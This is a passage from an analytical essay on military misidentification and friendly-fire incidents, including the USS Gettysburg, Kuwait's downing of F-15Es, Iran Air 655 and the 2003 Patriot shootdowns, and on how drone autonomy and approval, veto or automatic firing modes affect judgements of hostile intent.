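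The jets then received orders to return to the carrier. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) lists several problems aboard and above the cruiser at about the same time. The watch changed in the combat information center, where the crew identifies tracks and controls weapons. The crew had to reduce the ship's radar coverage because a helicopter was landing. The ship's IFF malfunctioned, and so did the radar of the E-2D Hawkeye, the aircraft that monitors the sky from above the fleet.

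The new watch did not know about the IFF fault, and people on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had landed. They saw two returning Super Hornets as "unknown" tracks and took them for cruise missiles. The investigation found that they should have recognized the mistake from "multiple data points", according to The Washington Times (2025).

At 11:25 p.m. the Gettysburg fired an SM-2, a long-range anti-aircraft missile, at the first jet, which had been refuelling other aircraft. The jet's two crew members watched the launch and assumed the target was a drone they had been looking for. Then the missile turned towards them. They ejected just before it struck, and both survived.

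About a minute later, the second crew saw another missile coming. The pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them after its motor burned out. The Gettysburg had also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire on it.

On the carrier, the strike group's legal officer noticed at 11:25 that a supposed missile had friendly tracks on it. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who was supervising the fight for the admiral, gave no order to cease fire or break off for almost five minutes. The cruiser had launched both missiles within about a minute, so only an immediate order could have prevented the second shot. After that, the delay mainly endangered the third aircraft and anything else the cruiser might have mistaken for a missile.

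### Technical, training and command causes

The technical faults had begun weeks earlier. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation's findings that Link 16 was "noticeably degraded" and that IFF failed in several ways. The display sometimes showed old replies and sometimes showed no Mode 5 replies. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. The Navy said it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system these ships use.

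Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives a more detailed explanation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote in early 2025, before the investigation came out, and relied on unnamed sources. According to Eyer, the cruiser's missile system automatically sends a Mode 5 query before any shot and will not fire at a target that gives a valid reply. He says Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position reports, and reports from the operators who identify aircraft by their radar emissions all depended on one of the ship's programs, and three faults in that program delayed them that night. Any of these messages could have identified the jet as friendly.

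Eyer adds that one operator received a valid IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted the radar. When the ship detected the jet again, someone marked it as an incoming missile. Another operator recognised the jet by its radar and reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking up, and the report got stuck. The published findings support Eyer on the IFF and Link 16 problems, but the details about the two operators rest on his unnamed sources.

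Press accounts disagree on how much the equipment mattered. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the shooting, though it also lists the IFF and radar faults. The investigation itself lists the condition of the ship's IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances behind the decision.

The ships' lack of practice together contributed to the mistake. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, and a planned ten-day joint exercise had been cut to two days because the Navy was short of refuelling ships. The Gettysburg's crew had not helped plan the strike, and many on watch did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return. A crew that had practised the return with this air wing would probably have expected jets on that path and questioned the missile label.

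Command failures let the known faults become dangerous. The crew did not properly report the IFF failures up the chain of command, and the strike group did little to address them. Some units received that night's air defence plan late or not at all. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, investigators found that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot. They called the captain's decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent". Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group.

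The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions only training, lack of cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people who saw the mistake did not object strongly enough. It leaves out the faults in IFF and Link 16. That fits the investigation's finding that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting, but it makes human error look like a larger part of the cause than it was. The faults turned friendly jets into unknown tracks, so the crew had to work out identities that the system normally supplies.

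### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Just over a year later, in the war between the United States and Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters. The jets went down at about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, while Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said the same day in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake. Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

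Later reports point to a fighter rather than the ground-based missile batteries that "air defences" suggests. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites people familiar with the matter who said at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible. Central Command declined to comment because the investigation was still open. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relays reports that one F/A-18 fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* cites a Wall Street Journal story that the pilot fired after the F-15Es appeared on local radar. None of these details has been officially confirmed.

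By late September 2026, neither government appeared to have published a final investigation. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that the Congressional Research Service, which provides research for US lawmakers, lists all three jets as lost to friendly fire. The listing confirms the friendly fire but does not explain how the mistake happened.

An explanation would need to establish whether the Kuwaiti side sent an IFF query, whether the F-15Es could answer the type it used, and what ground controllers told the pilot. If the reports about drones are right, the pilot had gone up to find slow drones but fired at fast jets. That would be a strange confusion, but Iranian aircraft were also attacking, so the pilot may have taken the F-15Es for enemy jets.

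Over both the Red Sea and Kuwait, the error spread to more than one aircraft. Once a crew believes that a group of tracks is hostile, it is likely to treat every aircraft in the group as hostile, so the mistakes are not independent. If they were, and the chance of mistaking one friendly jet for an enemy were 1 in 1,000, the chance of three in a row would be one in a billion. A pause after the first shot can therefore save more than one aircrew, if someone uses it to check whether the group really is hostile.

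### The drone that got through

The day before the F-15Es went down, an Iranian drone hit a US operations centre at Port Shuaiba, south of Kuwait City, and killed six American soldiers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, first spoke of a projectile that had got past air defences, and that the Pentagon confirmed a day later that it was a drone. The centre was in a working seaport more than 10 miles from Camp Arifjan, the main Army base.

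Survivors dispute the Pentagon's description of the site as well prepared. The Washington Examiner's *US troops detail chaos of deadliest strike on American forces* (2026) reports that more than 20 others were injured, and quotes one wounded soldier who put the site's defences against drones "in the none category". CBS News, which interviewed the survivors, reports that missile alarms had sounded in the hours before the strike.

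The two events show the harm that opposite errors can do. Kuwaiti forces treated three friendly jets as enemies and destroyed them, though nobody died, thanks to luck and good ejection seats. At Port Shuaiba, an enemy drone got through the defences and killed six people. The comparison is limited because nobody has shown that an operator saw the drone and judged it harmless. If the site had no means of detecting or stopping it, a more suspicious operator would have made no difference. It is also unknown whether news of the strike influenced the Kuwaiti pilot the next morning, though it probably made defenders across Kuwait quicker to suspect an attack.

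### Trading false alarms for misses

In identification, a false alarm means calling a friend hostile, and a miss means letting an enemy pass. With the same sensors and evidence, a defender can reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

Suppose software gives every track a threat score. Friendly tracks average 0 and hostile ones average 2, but individual scores scatter around those averages with a standard deviation of 1. The crew treats every track above a chosen score as hostile. For 95 friends and 5 enemies, the expected results are:

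| Score needed to call a track hostile | Friends called hostile | Enemies missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (cautious) | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 15 | 0.8 |
| 0 (aggressive) | 48 | 0.1 |
| 2, with sensors that raise the hostile average to 4 | 2.2 | 0.1 |

The aggressive setting misses two or three fewer enemies than the cautious one, but it treats half the friendly aircraft as hostile. Better sensors reduce misses without adding false alarms because they make friendly and enemy aircraft easier to tell apart.

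Where a commander should set the limit depends on the cost of each error. If the choice is to fire now or never, firing does less expected harm when the chance that the track is hostile exceeds

cost of hitting a friend ÷ (cost of hitting a friend + cost of letting an enemy through)

If a missile hitting the ship is nine times as bad as losing a friendly jet, firing does less expected harm than holding fire once the chance that a track is hostile exceeds 10%. By that reasoning, a crew should fire at a silent track with a 21% chance of being hostile, even though it is probably a friend.

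The formula explains why ships under attack are so quick to fire, but it leaves out the fact that a crew can often wait. Twenty seconds may be enough to repeat the IFF query, call the carrier or check a flight schedule, and any of these could completely change the odds. Waiting does harm only when it uses up the last of the time budget, and the Navy's investigators found that the strike group had time to prevent the shooting.

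### When drones and crewed aircraft look alike

Speed and height distinguish a missile from a drone more easily than a drone from a slow crewed aircraft. A propeller-driven attack drone at 50 m/s, a helicopter at 60 m/s and a light aeroplane can all produce slow tracks a few hundred feet up. The aeroplane normally gives a larger radar echo, but echo size changes with the viewing angle. Some radars can detect the flicker of turning blades, which helps to identify a helicopter but is less useful for telling a propeller-driven drone from a propeller-driven aeroplane.

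Eyesight is unreliable at night because a single light gives almost no clue to its distance. An airliner flying at 250 m/s 20 km away crosses an observer's view at the same rate as a drone flying at 12.5 m/s 1 km away. In late 2024, the FBI received more than 5,000 tips about mysterious drones in and around New Jersey, which produced about 100 leads. US agencies concluded that the sightings included lawful drones, aeroplanes, helicopters and stars. People watching for drones tend to mistake other things for them, and armed soldiers guarding a base after a drone alert can make the same mistake.

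Friendly drones are at risk too. Business Insider reports that a German warship in the Red Sea targeted a US MQ-9 Reaper, a large remotely piloted drone, in February 2024, but a malfunction in the ship's radar system kept the missiles from reaching it. German officials said at the time that the crew had first asked allied forces in the area whether the drone was theirs, and nobody had claimed it. Silence from allies, like silence from a transponder, is weak evidence that a drone is hostile, because the question may not have reached the people who knew the answer.

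### What better automation would have prevented

Some of the Gettysburg's errors look easy to prevent with simple software. The most useful addition would probably have been a program that monitored the IFF system itself. Suppose 20 aircraft are in the air that the crew already knows to be friendly, such as the ship's own helicopter and jets that have just taken off. If 98% of replies normally get through, the chance that four or more of the 20 fail to reply is about 0.06%. If that happened, the program could warn the crew that IFF was failing. The crew could then treat silence as only weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile, and the warning would remain in place when the watch changed.

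A running count of jets launched and landed would also have helped. People on the carrier knew which jets were still flying, while people on the cruiser thought they had all come back. If their display had shown several jets still due, they would have had a reason to look again at two unknown tracks heading for the carrier.

Software could also keep a track's identity through a short gap in radar coverage. But after three minutes, an aircraft flying at 200 m/s could be anywhere within 36 km of its last position, and a program that still kept the old identity might assign that identity to a missile.

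More automation would have done little about the messages that, by Eyer's account, got stuck. The ship's automatic safeguard against shooting friendly aircraft depended on a reply that never reached it. The crew also relied on the automation, and investigators blamed a false belief that IFF and Link 16 were working properly. Without the missing data, a more sophisticated identification program could have reached the same wrong answer and displayed it as more certain. Independent sources of data and an alarm for any message that fails to arrive would do more good than a better calculation.

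The cease-fire order took so long mainly because of a command failure. A hold-fire button that stopped every weapon in the strike group at once could be faster than giving the order over a crowded radio circuit. But someone would still have to decide to press it based on one person's alarmed report, while believing that enemy missiles might be on their way. Crews can practise that decision, but the Gettysburg's shortened exercise left little time to do so.

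It is too early to say what would have saved the F-15Es. If the Kuwaiti pilot never received information that a ground controller had, a shared display might have prevented the loss. If the two air forces' IFF systems could not process each other's signals, the remedy is compatible equipment. At Port Shuaiba, software could have helped only if there had been a sensor to supply it with data and a weapon available to respond to its warning.

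Letting a computer fire by itself would not have helped with any of the mistaken identifications, and it would have given people less time to object. The danger of a fast system acting on a wrong identification was already clear in 2003, when Patriot missile batteries shot down allied jets over Iraq.

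## Judging hostile intent from an aircraft's behaviour

Even when a crew knows who operates an aircraft, it must still judge what the aircraft is about to do. An enemy patrol aircraft may only be watching, and an airliner on its normal route may look as if it is starting an attack. Crews judge intent from how an aircraft moves, what it transmits and when it stays silent. In 1988, the crew of a US cruiser mistook an airliner for an attacker and shot it down, killing everyone on board. The airliner's pilots could have answered a call or turned away. A drone may be unable to do either, and it may turn suddenly only because it has lost its radio link.

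### What counts as hostile intent

US forces follow standing rules of engagement from 2005. Large parts are secret, but a textbook for military lawyers, the Operational Law Handbook's *Rules of Engagement* (2020), gives the main definitions. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against US forces, or against people or property they have orders to protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of these. Both definitions also cover force meant to stop US forces from carrying out their mission. Commanders at any level may decide that force is imminent, based on everything they know at the time, and "imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous".

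An aircraft's identity and capability do not establish hostile intent. A ship's crew might correctly identify an Iranian fighter and know that it carries a missile that can reach them, even though it has not attacked and may not be about to. Under the US rules, the crew can fire on the basis of identity alone only if a senior authority has declared the whole force hostile. Otherwise, there must be a hostile act or hostile intent before they fire in self-defence. They should try to calm the situation if time allows, but the rules do not require it.

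Hostile intent is defined in terms of the threat, so a crew need not establish what any person wanted. If a drone is diving at their ship, they can defend themselves without knowing whether an operator, a program or a fault is causing the dive. The cause matters more to people who later have to decide what the dive meant, because they could misattribute intent by mistaking a fault for a government's decision to attack.

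When soldiers interpret hostile intent broadly, they protect themselves but endanger everyone near them. Gaston (2017) describes how international forces in Afghanistan killed some civilians for coming too close to checkpoints or convoys and others for running away. If soldiers can treat both approaching and leaving as threats, a harmless person has no safe way to behave. An aircraft near a ship with a nervous crew can be in much the same position.

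### What each cue can show

Crews watch for a fairly small set of cues, and each has at least one harmless explanation:

| Cue | What it can show | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Course towards the ship | The aircraft could reach the ship | The ship is under an air route |
| Speed | Which types of aircraft it could be | Fighters and airliners overlap |
| Loss of height | It may be preparing to attack | It is landing or avoiding something |
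| Radar emissions | The type of radar, and sometimes what it is tracking | The pilot is using a weather radar |
| No radio reply | Nobody heard the call, or somebody ignored it | The crew is busy or on another frequency |
| No reaction to a warning | The pilot may be determined to continue | The pilot did not notice it, or has no safe way to turn |

Speed is often less useful than it seems. Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) gives typical speeds for the two aircraft that the cruiser's crew confused. Iranian F-14 fighters patrolled at 350 to 400 knots, while Airbus airliners climbed at 350 to 370 knots and cruised at 450 to 460, so an aircraft at 380 knots could easily be either.

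Obeying a warning can also be dangerous. In June 1988, another US warship in the Gulf, USS Halyburton, challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as instructed and almost hit another airliner. A pilot may therefore have good reason to hesitate before following a warship's instructions.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. At 10:17 local time, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. The Iranian air force also used that airfield, and the airliner's route led almost directly over the cruiser. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the Vincennes hit the airliner, killing all of the roughly 290 people on board.

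The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the whole flight. Fogarty, the rear admiral who led the investigation, compared the recording with what people in the control room said they had seen:

| | What the system recorded | What operators reported |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder code | Civil code only | A military code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Height at launch | About 12,950 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending, in several accounts |
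| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Route | Inside the airway, 3.4 nautical miles (6 km) from its centre | Away from the usual line, moving into an attack position |

Before the airliner took off, the crew already had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas about a week earlier, and there were intelligence warnings of trouble around the 4 July holiday. A standing order required ships to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The fleet's orders also included a warning that a suicide attacker would probably behave normally until the last moment. That may well have been true, but it meant that flying normally could not clear an aircraft of suspicion.

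The false identification probably began with a stray transponder reply from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. One operator announced an F-14, and another labelled it that on the large display. The label then affected how the crew treated other evidence. They addressed the aircraft on the military distress frequency as an "Iranian fighter" and later as an "Iranian F-14", although the fleet had been briefed that airliners would not answer there. On the civil distress frequency, they addressed it as an unidentified aircraft and gave its course, speed and height. The investigators found that such warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship meant. They also thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and two control centres to be listening. The crew took his silence as more evidence of a threat.

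At least one officer doubted the label. He jumped up and said the aircraft might be an airliner, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to show he had heard. Rogers's superiors had already agreed that he could fire at 20 nautical miles (37 km) if the aircraft ignored the warnings. When it reached that distance, he waited because nobody had detected a fighter's radar.

Rogers was directing the fight against the gunboats at the same time. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to bring the other to bear had thrown books and equipment across the control room. He learned of the aircraft less than four minutes before he decided to fire. When it was between 15 and 12 nautical miles away, an operator began to report that it was losing height. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed this on without checking the readout in front of him, which would have shown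 the aircraft climbing. Rogers's large displays could not show height. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of lost height and his decision.

A psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy suggested that the operator had experienced "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was convinced an F-14 was attacking and unconsciously made the data fit the attack he expected. Fogarty also considered that the operator may simply have misread his display, or called out distances that his listeners took for heights. Some errors came from memory. The 7,800 feet that several people remembered matches the airliner's height about half a minute after the missiles struck, as it fell towards the sea.

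Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that any single report would have decided the outcome. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the crew would have treated the aircraft as unidentified and assumed hostile. Rogers's pause at 20 nautical miles supports Crist's view, because it shows that a missing cue could still make him wait. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system.

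Another US ship, USS Sides, tracked the same airliner from about 18 nautical miles away, and her captain judged it no threat. He considered how far away it would pass, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar emissions, and earlier experience. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for him, but he had many of the same facts and was not fighting gunboats.

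Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he received, and that no US personnel were negligent. The investigators had neither the airliner's flight recorder nor its wreckage, so they partly inferred what the pilot did. The evidence of errors by the ship's crew is much stronger because it comes from the ship's own recording.

The crew's false reading lasted only a few minutes, but it also became the US government's first public account of what the Iranian aircraft did. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe at first described an aircraft diving at more than 500 mph (about 430 knots) outside its corridor. He was wrong about the dive, the speed and the corridor.

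### No reply and no reaction

The loss of Flight 655 is a useful baseline because autonomy played no part in it. The ship's crew misread an aircraft whose pilots were flying it as planned. Some of the same cues are much weaker signs of intent when nobody is aboard.

Small drones usually carry no voice radio, so they cannot answer a radio call, whatever their operator intends. Larger remotely piloted aircraft can relay the operator's voice, but only while the control link works. A reply is still useful because it shows somebody responsible is listening.

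Interception signals have the same weakness. International civil aviation rules set out a visual code for when radio contact fails. The intercepting pilot flies slightly ahead, rocks the aircraft's wings and flashes its lights, then turns slowly onto the course the other pilot should follow. The other pilot rocks their wings in reply and follows. A sharp climbing turn away by the interceptor means the other aircraft may continue. A pilot who cannot comply switches all the aircraft's lights on and off at regular intervals.

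The code of interception signals depends on a person who can see the interceptor and steer the aircraft. A remote operator may have the camera pointed at the ground, and a satellite link can delay their view and their response by a second or more. If the link has failed, the operator can't see the interceptor or respond. A propeller-driven drone flying at 50 m/s is too slow for most fighters to stay alongside. An autonomous aircraft would need sensors and software designed to recognise the signals, and if it failed to recognise them, that wouldn't show that its owner had chosen to ignore them.

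A warship can threaten an aircraft by aiming its fire control radar at it, and a fighter pilot with a warning receiver will notice. In 1988, US ships expected no reaction from airliners because they do not normally carry such receivers. Many small drones have none either, so the crew can infer very little about a drone's intent if it stays on course.

### Turns that nobody ordered

A turn towards a ship is usually stronger evidence of hostile intent than silence, but jamming can cause one. Suppose false navigation signals make a drone flying along a border calculate its position as 5 km too far east. Its autopilot steers west to correct the error and takes the drone 5 km west of its route, perhaps into another country. The turn looks deliberate to observers, but the autopilot made it to keep the drone on the route its owner approved. If the observers' own forces are jamming the area, the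 jamming may have caused the turn.

A drone that loses its control link may fly a preset route home, which can alarm the crew of a ship that lies between the drone and its base. A turn to avoid another aircraft can also look like an approach, but it often ends within a minute, so a crew with time to watch can learn something from whether the drone keeps coming. A drone that adjusts its course each time the ship moves is much more worrying than one that makes a single turn.

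Radio emissions are harder to interpret when the aircraft is a drone. A working video and control link suggests that somebody is steering the drone, or at least watching. If no link can be detected, the link may have failed, the drone may be trailing a control cable, or it may be flying by itself. The absence of a radar signal made Rogers wait, but it would be weak reassurance about an attack drone that finds its target with a camera.

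Several suspicious signs can come from one cause, as when a computer fault blocks both IFF and Link 16. Suppose 5 in 100 approaching aircraft are attackers, and all of them show three cues: no radio reply, no response to interception signals, and an unexplained turn. Suppose also that one in five harmless crewed aircraft shows each cue. If these cues have unrelated causes, fewer than 1 in 100 harmless aircraft would show all three, so an aircraft showing all three would be about 87% likely to be an attacker.

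Suppose the aircraft are drones, and one in five of the harmless ones has lost its link, which causes all three cues. Nineteen harmless drones then look exactly like the five attackers, so a drone showing the cues has a 21% chance of being an attacker. A crew that relied on its experience with crewed aircraft would be far too sure that the drone was attacking. The numbers are illustrative, but a crew could make this error even if everyone read the displays correctly.

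A drone's course, speed and distance still show whether it could hit the ship and how soon. If the drone is close and diving, the crew may have to act no matter what caused the dive.

### Does autonomy make misattribution more likely?

Writers on military AI often argue that uncrewed aircraft will make such mistakes more common. The argument has four premises:

1. Observers infer an owner's intent from an aircraft's behaviour.
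2. An autonomous aircraft's behaviour is a weaker guide to its owner's intent than a pilot's behaviour would be.
3. Observers make too little allowance for this.
4. They have no time to ask the owner.

If all four hold, people will more often mistake software behaviour or a malfunction for a deliberate choice. The Forge's *Autonomous and Automated Weapon Systems and Traditional Dynamics Conflict Escalation* lists the difficulty of telling a machine's error from deliberate hostile action as one of three ways such systems could escalate a conflict.

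Observers infer an aircraft's intent partly from its behaviour and partly from other information. Rogers gave the investigators 16 reasons for treating Flight 655 as hostile. About nine concerned the aircraft's movements, signals or silence, and at least two of those were false. The rest concerned matters such as the F-14s at Bandar Abbas, the holiday warning, and the fact that the ship's defences became less effective at close range. So a clearer signal from the aircraft might have helped less than one would think, because the crew's expectations were already shaping what they saw.

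The premise about weaker evidence is harder to assess because it depends on the kind of drone. CIMSEC, a forum on maritime security, argues that the more autonomously an uncrewed vessel operates, the easier it is to trace its behaviour to its programming, but the harder it is to tell whether people intended a particular action. The same reasoning applies to aircraft that choose their own manoeuvres, but much less to a cruise missile on a preset route, because somebody chose that route in advance and the missile has no pilot who might depart from it.

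Uncrewed aircraft can also be harder to interpret, even when a person fully controls them. CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* argues that these aircraft change how states signal to each other, partly because a state can threaten force while exposing fewer of its own people. A commander who sends a pilot close to a warship risks the pilot's life, which suggests that the commander takes the matter seriously. Sending a drone on the same path risks only equipment, so it reveals less about how far the commander is willing to go.

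Machines could, however, be easier to read than people, because software that follows fixed rules does the same thing each time, while a frightened pilot is less consistent. An observer who knows that a certain drone always climbs, circles for ten minutes and flies home after losing its link can recognise the pattern. This is a good argument for simple drones, and it would favour fixed lost-link behaviour over improvisation.

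But the observer has to know the drone's type, rules and present condition, and an opponent has good reasons to hide all three, because predictable aircraft are easier to shoot down and an attacker could copy their harmless behaviour. A software update can make old observations misleading. Fixed rules can also produce strange actions in situations their designers did not foresee, a danger that Just Security's *The Path to War Is Paved with Obscure Intentions* compares with the behaviour of driverless cars. Trained software is even harder to predict, and the language model that Sharifi and colleagues trained did not always follow the rules it had been taught.

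The claim that observers make too little allowance has the least direct evidence. Rogers cited the lack of replies on both distress frequencies, although the fleet's briefing had said that airliners would not answer on one of them. A crew under pressure thus gave weight to a cue they had reason to discount, but this doesn't show how crews treat an aircraft they know is autonomous. They might trust its behaviour too much or dismiss a deliberate probe as a malfunction. A state could encourage the second mistake by sending drones on hostile missions and calling them faulty afterwards.

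Just Security cites research suggesting that national security experts are less forgiving of accidents involving AI-directed systems than of human errors. Even when they know that a machine made the mistake, they may want to punish a rival for letting it make lethal decisions, so better identification of malfunctions would not remove this danger.

CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* suggests that people may worry less about escalation when they use or attack uncrewed systems, but may also be more patient when only a machine is at risk. A commander who can accept losing a drone can wait for clearer evidence of hostile intent before defending it. The commander probably wouldn't be as patient if a drone were heading for a ship with several hundred people on board.

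How much time there is to ask about an aircraft's intent depends on who is deciding. The crew of the Vincennes had seven minutes after detecting the airliner and used part of them to send repeated warnings, but received no answer. A crew facing a slow drone may have more time but still have nobody to call. Governments can usually wait longer before deciding what an incident meant, because their survival does not depend on the next 30 seconds. The argument that there is no time to ask therefore applies much more strongly to the decision to fire than to the conclusion that another state planned an attack.

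The argument gives good reason to expect more misreadings per encounter when lost links, jamming or unfamiliar software are common, but it does not establish how many more. No published investigation appears to describe a shooting in which a crew mistook an autonomous aircraft's own choice for an order from its owner. Most of the evidence concerns crewed aircraft, remotely piloted drones or general reasoning about machines. A simulator experiment could fill part of the gap by showing crews identical tracks and telling some that a pilot is aboard and others that software is choosing the route. The difference between their judgements would show how much allowance crews make for the software.

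### Making behaviour easier to read

States could publish what their drones will do after losing a link. A useful announcement would be specific, for instance that the drone will climb to a certain height, circle for ten minutes and then fly away from the border. But an announcement is easy to imitate. Sterbenz explains in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* that a signal between adversaries is often credible only if a bluffer would lose too much by sending it. Turning away is credible in roughly this sense, because an attacker who does it loses time and moves further from the target. Circling overhead is much less reassuring, since a loitering munition does the same before it dives.

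A drone could also broadcast its status. US civil controllers already recognise a transponder code, 7400, for an uncrewed aircraft that has lost its control link. A military version could warn nearby crews not to expect the drone to answer or respond to interception. It would also reveal the drone's position to the enemy, and an attacker could send the same code. CIMSEC describes how a state might similarly be tempted to claim that it cannot recall a vessel when it secretly can. Broadcasts are therefore most useful between friendly forces, over civil air routes, and between rivals who are not fighting and want to avoid an accident.

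Rivals could agree on such practices in advance. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) proposes confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems, mainly to prevent dangerous incidents between the United States and China. It suggests that two powerful states could start and others join later, or that like-minded states could agree first. Existing agreements do not fully cover drones. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) argues that a Russian fighter's manoeuvres around a US drone over the Black Sea in 2023 would have broken the two countries' agreement on incidents at sea if the drone had carried a crew.

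Hotlines are too slow for a crew with a minute left to decide, but they can help governments find out afterwards whether a drone malfunctioned. They work only if the other side is willing to answer. In 2024, War on the Rocks reported that the United States and China had not been using their military links, even though close encounters had become more frequent. Chinese officials seemed to regard contact as a reward for better American behaviour, which would make the line least available in a crisis.

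The observing side can improve its own displays and procedures without an opponent's agreement. After the loss of Flight 655, Crowe recommended showing on the large display whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and having a senior operator confirm any report that changed the picture just before firing. Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment*, later used studies of US Navy crews to propose guidelines for a display that helps crews judge threats. For drones, a useful display would show which cues a lost link could explain, so that the crew doesn't count several effects of one fault as separate signs of hostile intent. It would also need to keep a doubt such as "possible airliner" visible after someone has raised it.

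## Who decides when there is little time

A display that keeps uncertainty visible helps only if someone still has time to act on it. Where a missile could arrive in less than a minute, commanders often delegate part of the decision to software in advance. How much authority they give up depends largely on what the software does if the person monitoring it does nothing.

### Approval, veto and automatic action

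In approval mode, the machine proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. In veto mode, it announces an action and carries it out when a countdown ends, unless a person stops it. In automatic mode, it acts without further human input. People make their decision earlier, when they set the limits and switch the mode on.

| Level | What the person must do | When | If the person does nothing |
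|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Consent to each action | While the action can still work | The machine does not act |
| Veto | Spot a wrong action and stop it | Before the countdown ends | The machine acts |
| Automatic | Set the limits and switch the mode on | Before the threat appears | The machine acts once the mode is on |

Writers on autonomous weapons often speak of a human "in the loop", who must approve an attack, or "on the loop", who can intervene. The level of human control is partly a choice. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril. It can carry out a whole attack with an operator only supervising, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision. A commander could therefore change the level of control without changing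 the drone. One weapon can also have different levels for different targets, for instance firing automatically at ballistic missiles but needing approval to fire at aircraft.

### When a veto comes too late

Suppose a battery's software counts down for 15 seconds before it fires, about as long as Patriot missile crews had for a veto in the Iraq war, according to Cummings and Mitchell. The operator takes three seconds to notice the countdown and two to press the button. That leaves ten seconds to work out whether the target is hostile. If this takes 30 seconds on average, and varies in the same way as the task times in the queue model, the operator finishes in time in 28% of cases.

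Suppose the software proposes 100 launches, 95 at missiles and five at friendly jets it has mistaken for missiles. Suppose also that a check always gives the right answer if it is finished.

| Level | Missiles fired on | Friendly jets fired on |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 95 | 5 |
| Veto | 95 | 3.6 |
| Approval, only after a finished check | 27 | 0 |

The veto saves fewer than two of the five jets. Requiring approval saves all five but lets 68 missiles through, which no crew under attack would accept. Real operators would probably start approving shots before they had finished checking, and automation bias makes that more likely when the software is right 95 times in 100. The results would then approach those of automatic fire, even though a person had approved each shot.

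An operator could also stop every launch they do not understand. This is sensible when firing can wait, but against an incoming missile it has the same result as strict approval. Extending the countdown from 15 to 30 seconds helps more. The operator then finishes 57% of the checks, and the battery fires on about two of the five jets.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies each object by flight characteristics such as speed and path. Crews can run the system semi-automatically, with a person ordering each launch, or automatically, because a ballistic missile attack may leave no time for a person to give the order. In the first two weeks of the Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets, killing three airmen.

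Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when an air-defence battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply, and fired, killing the Tornado's crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

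The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found that the crew had about a minute to decide and followed their rules for self-defence. It identified several causes:

- The criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered the many types in use around the world.
- The Tornado's transponder had probably failed, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of IFF query.
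- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of other air traffic.
- The crew had trained to recognise generic threats, but not to spot false alarms.

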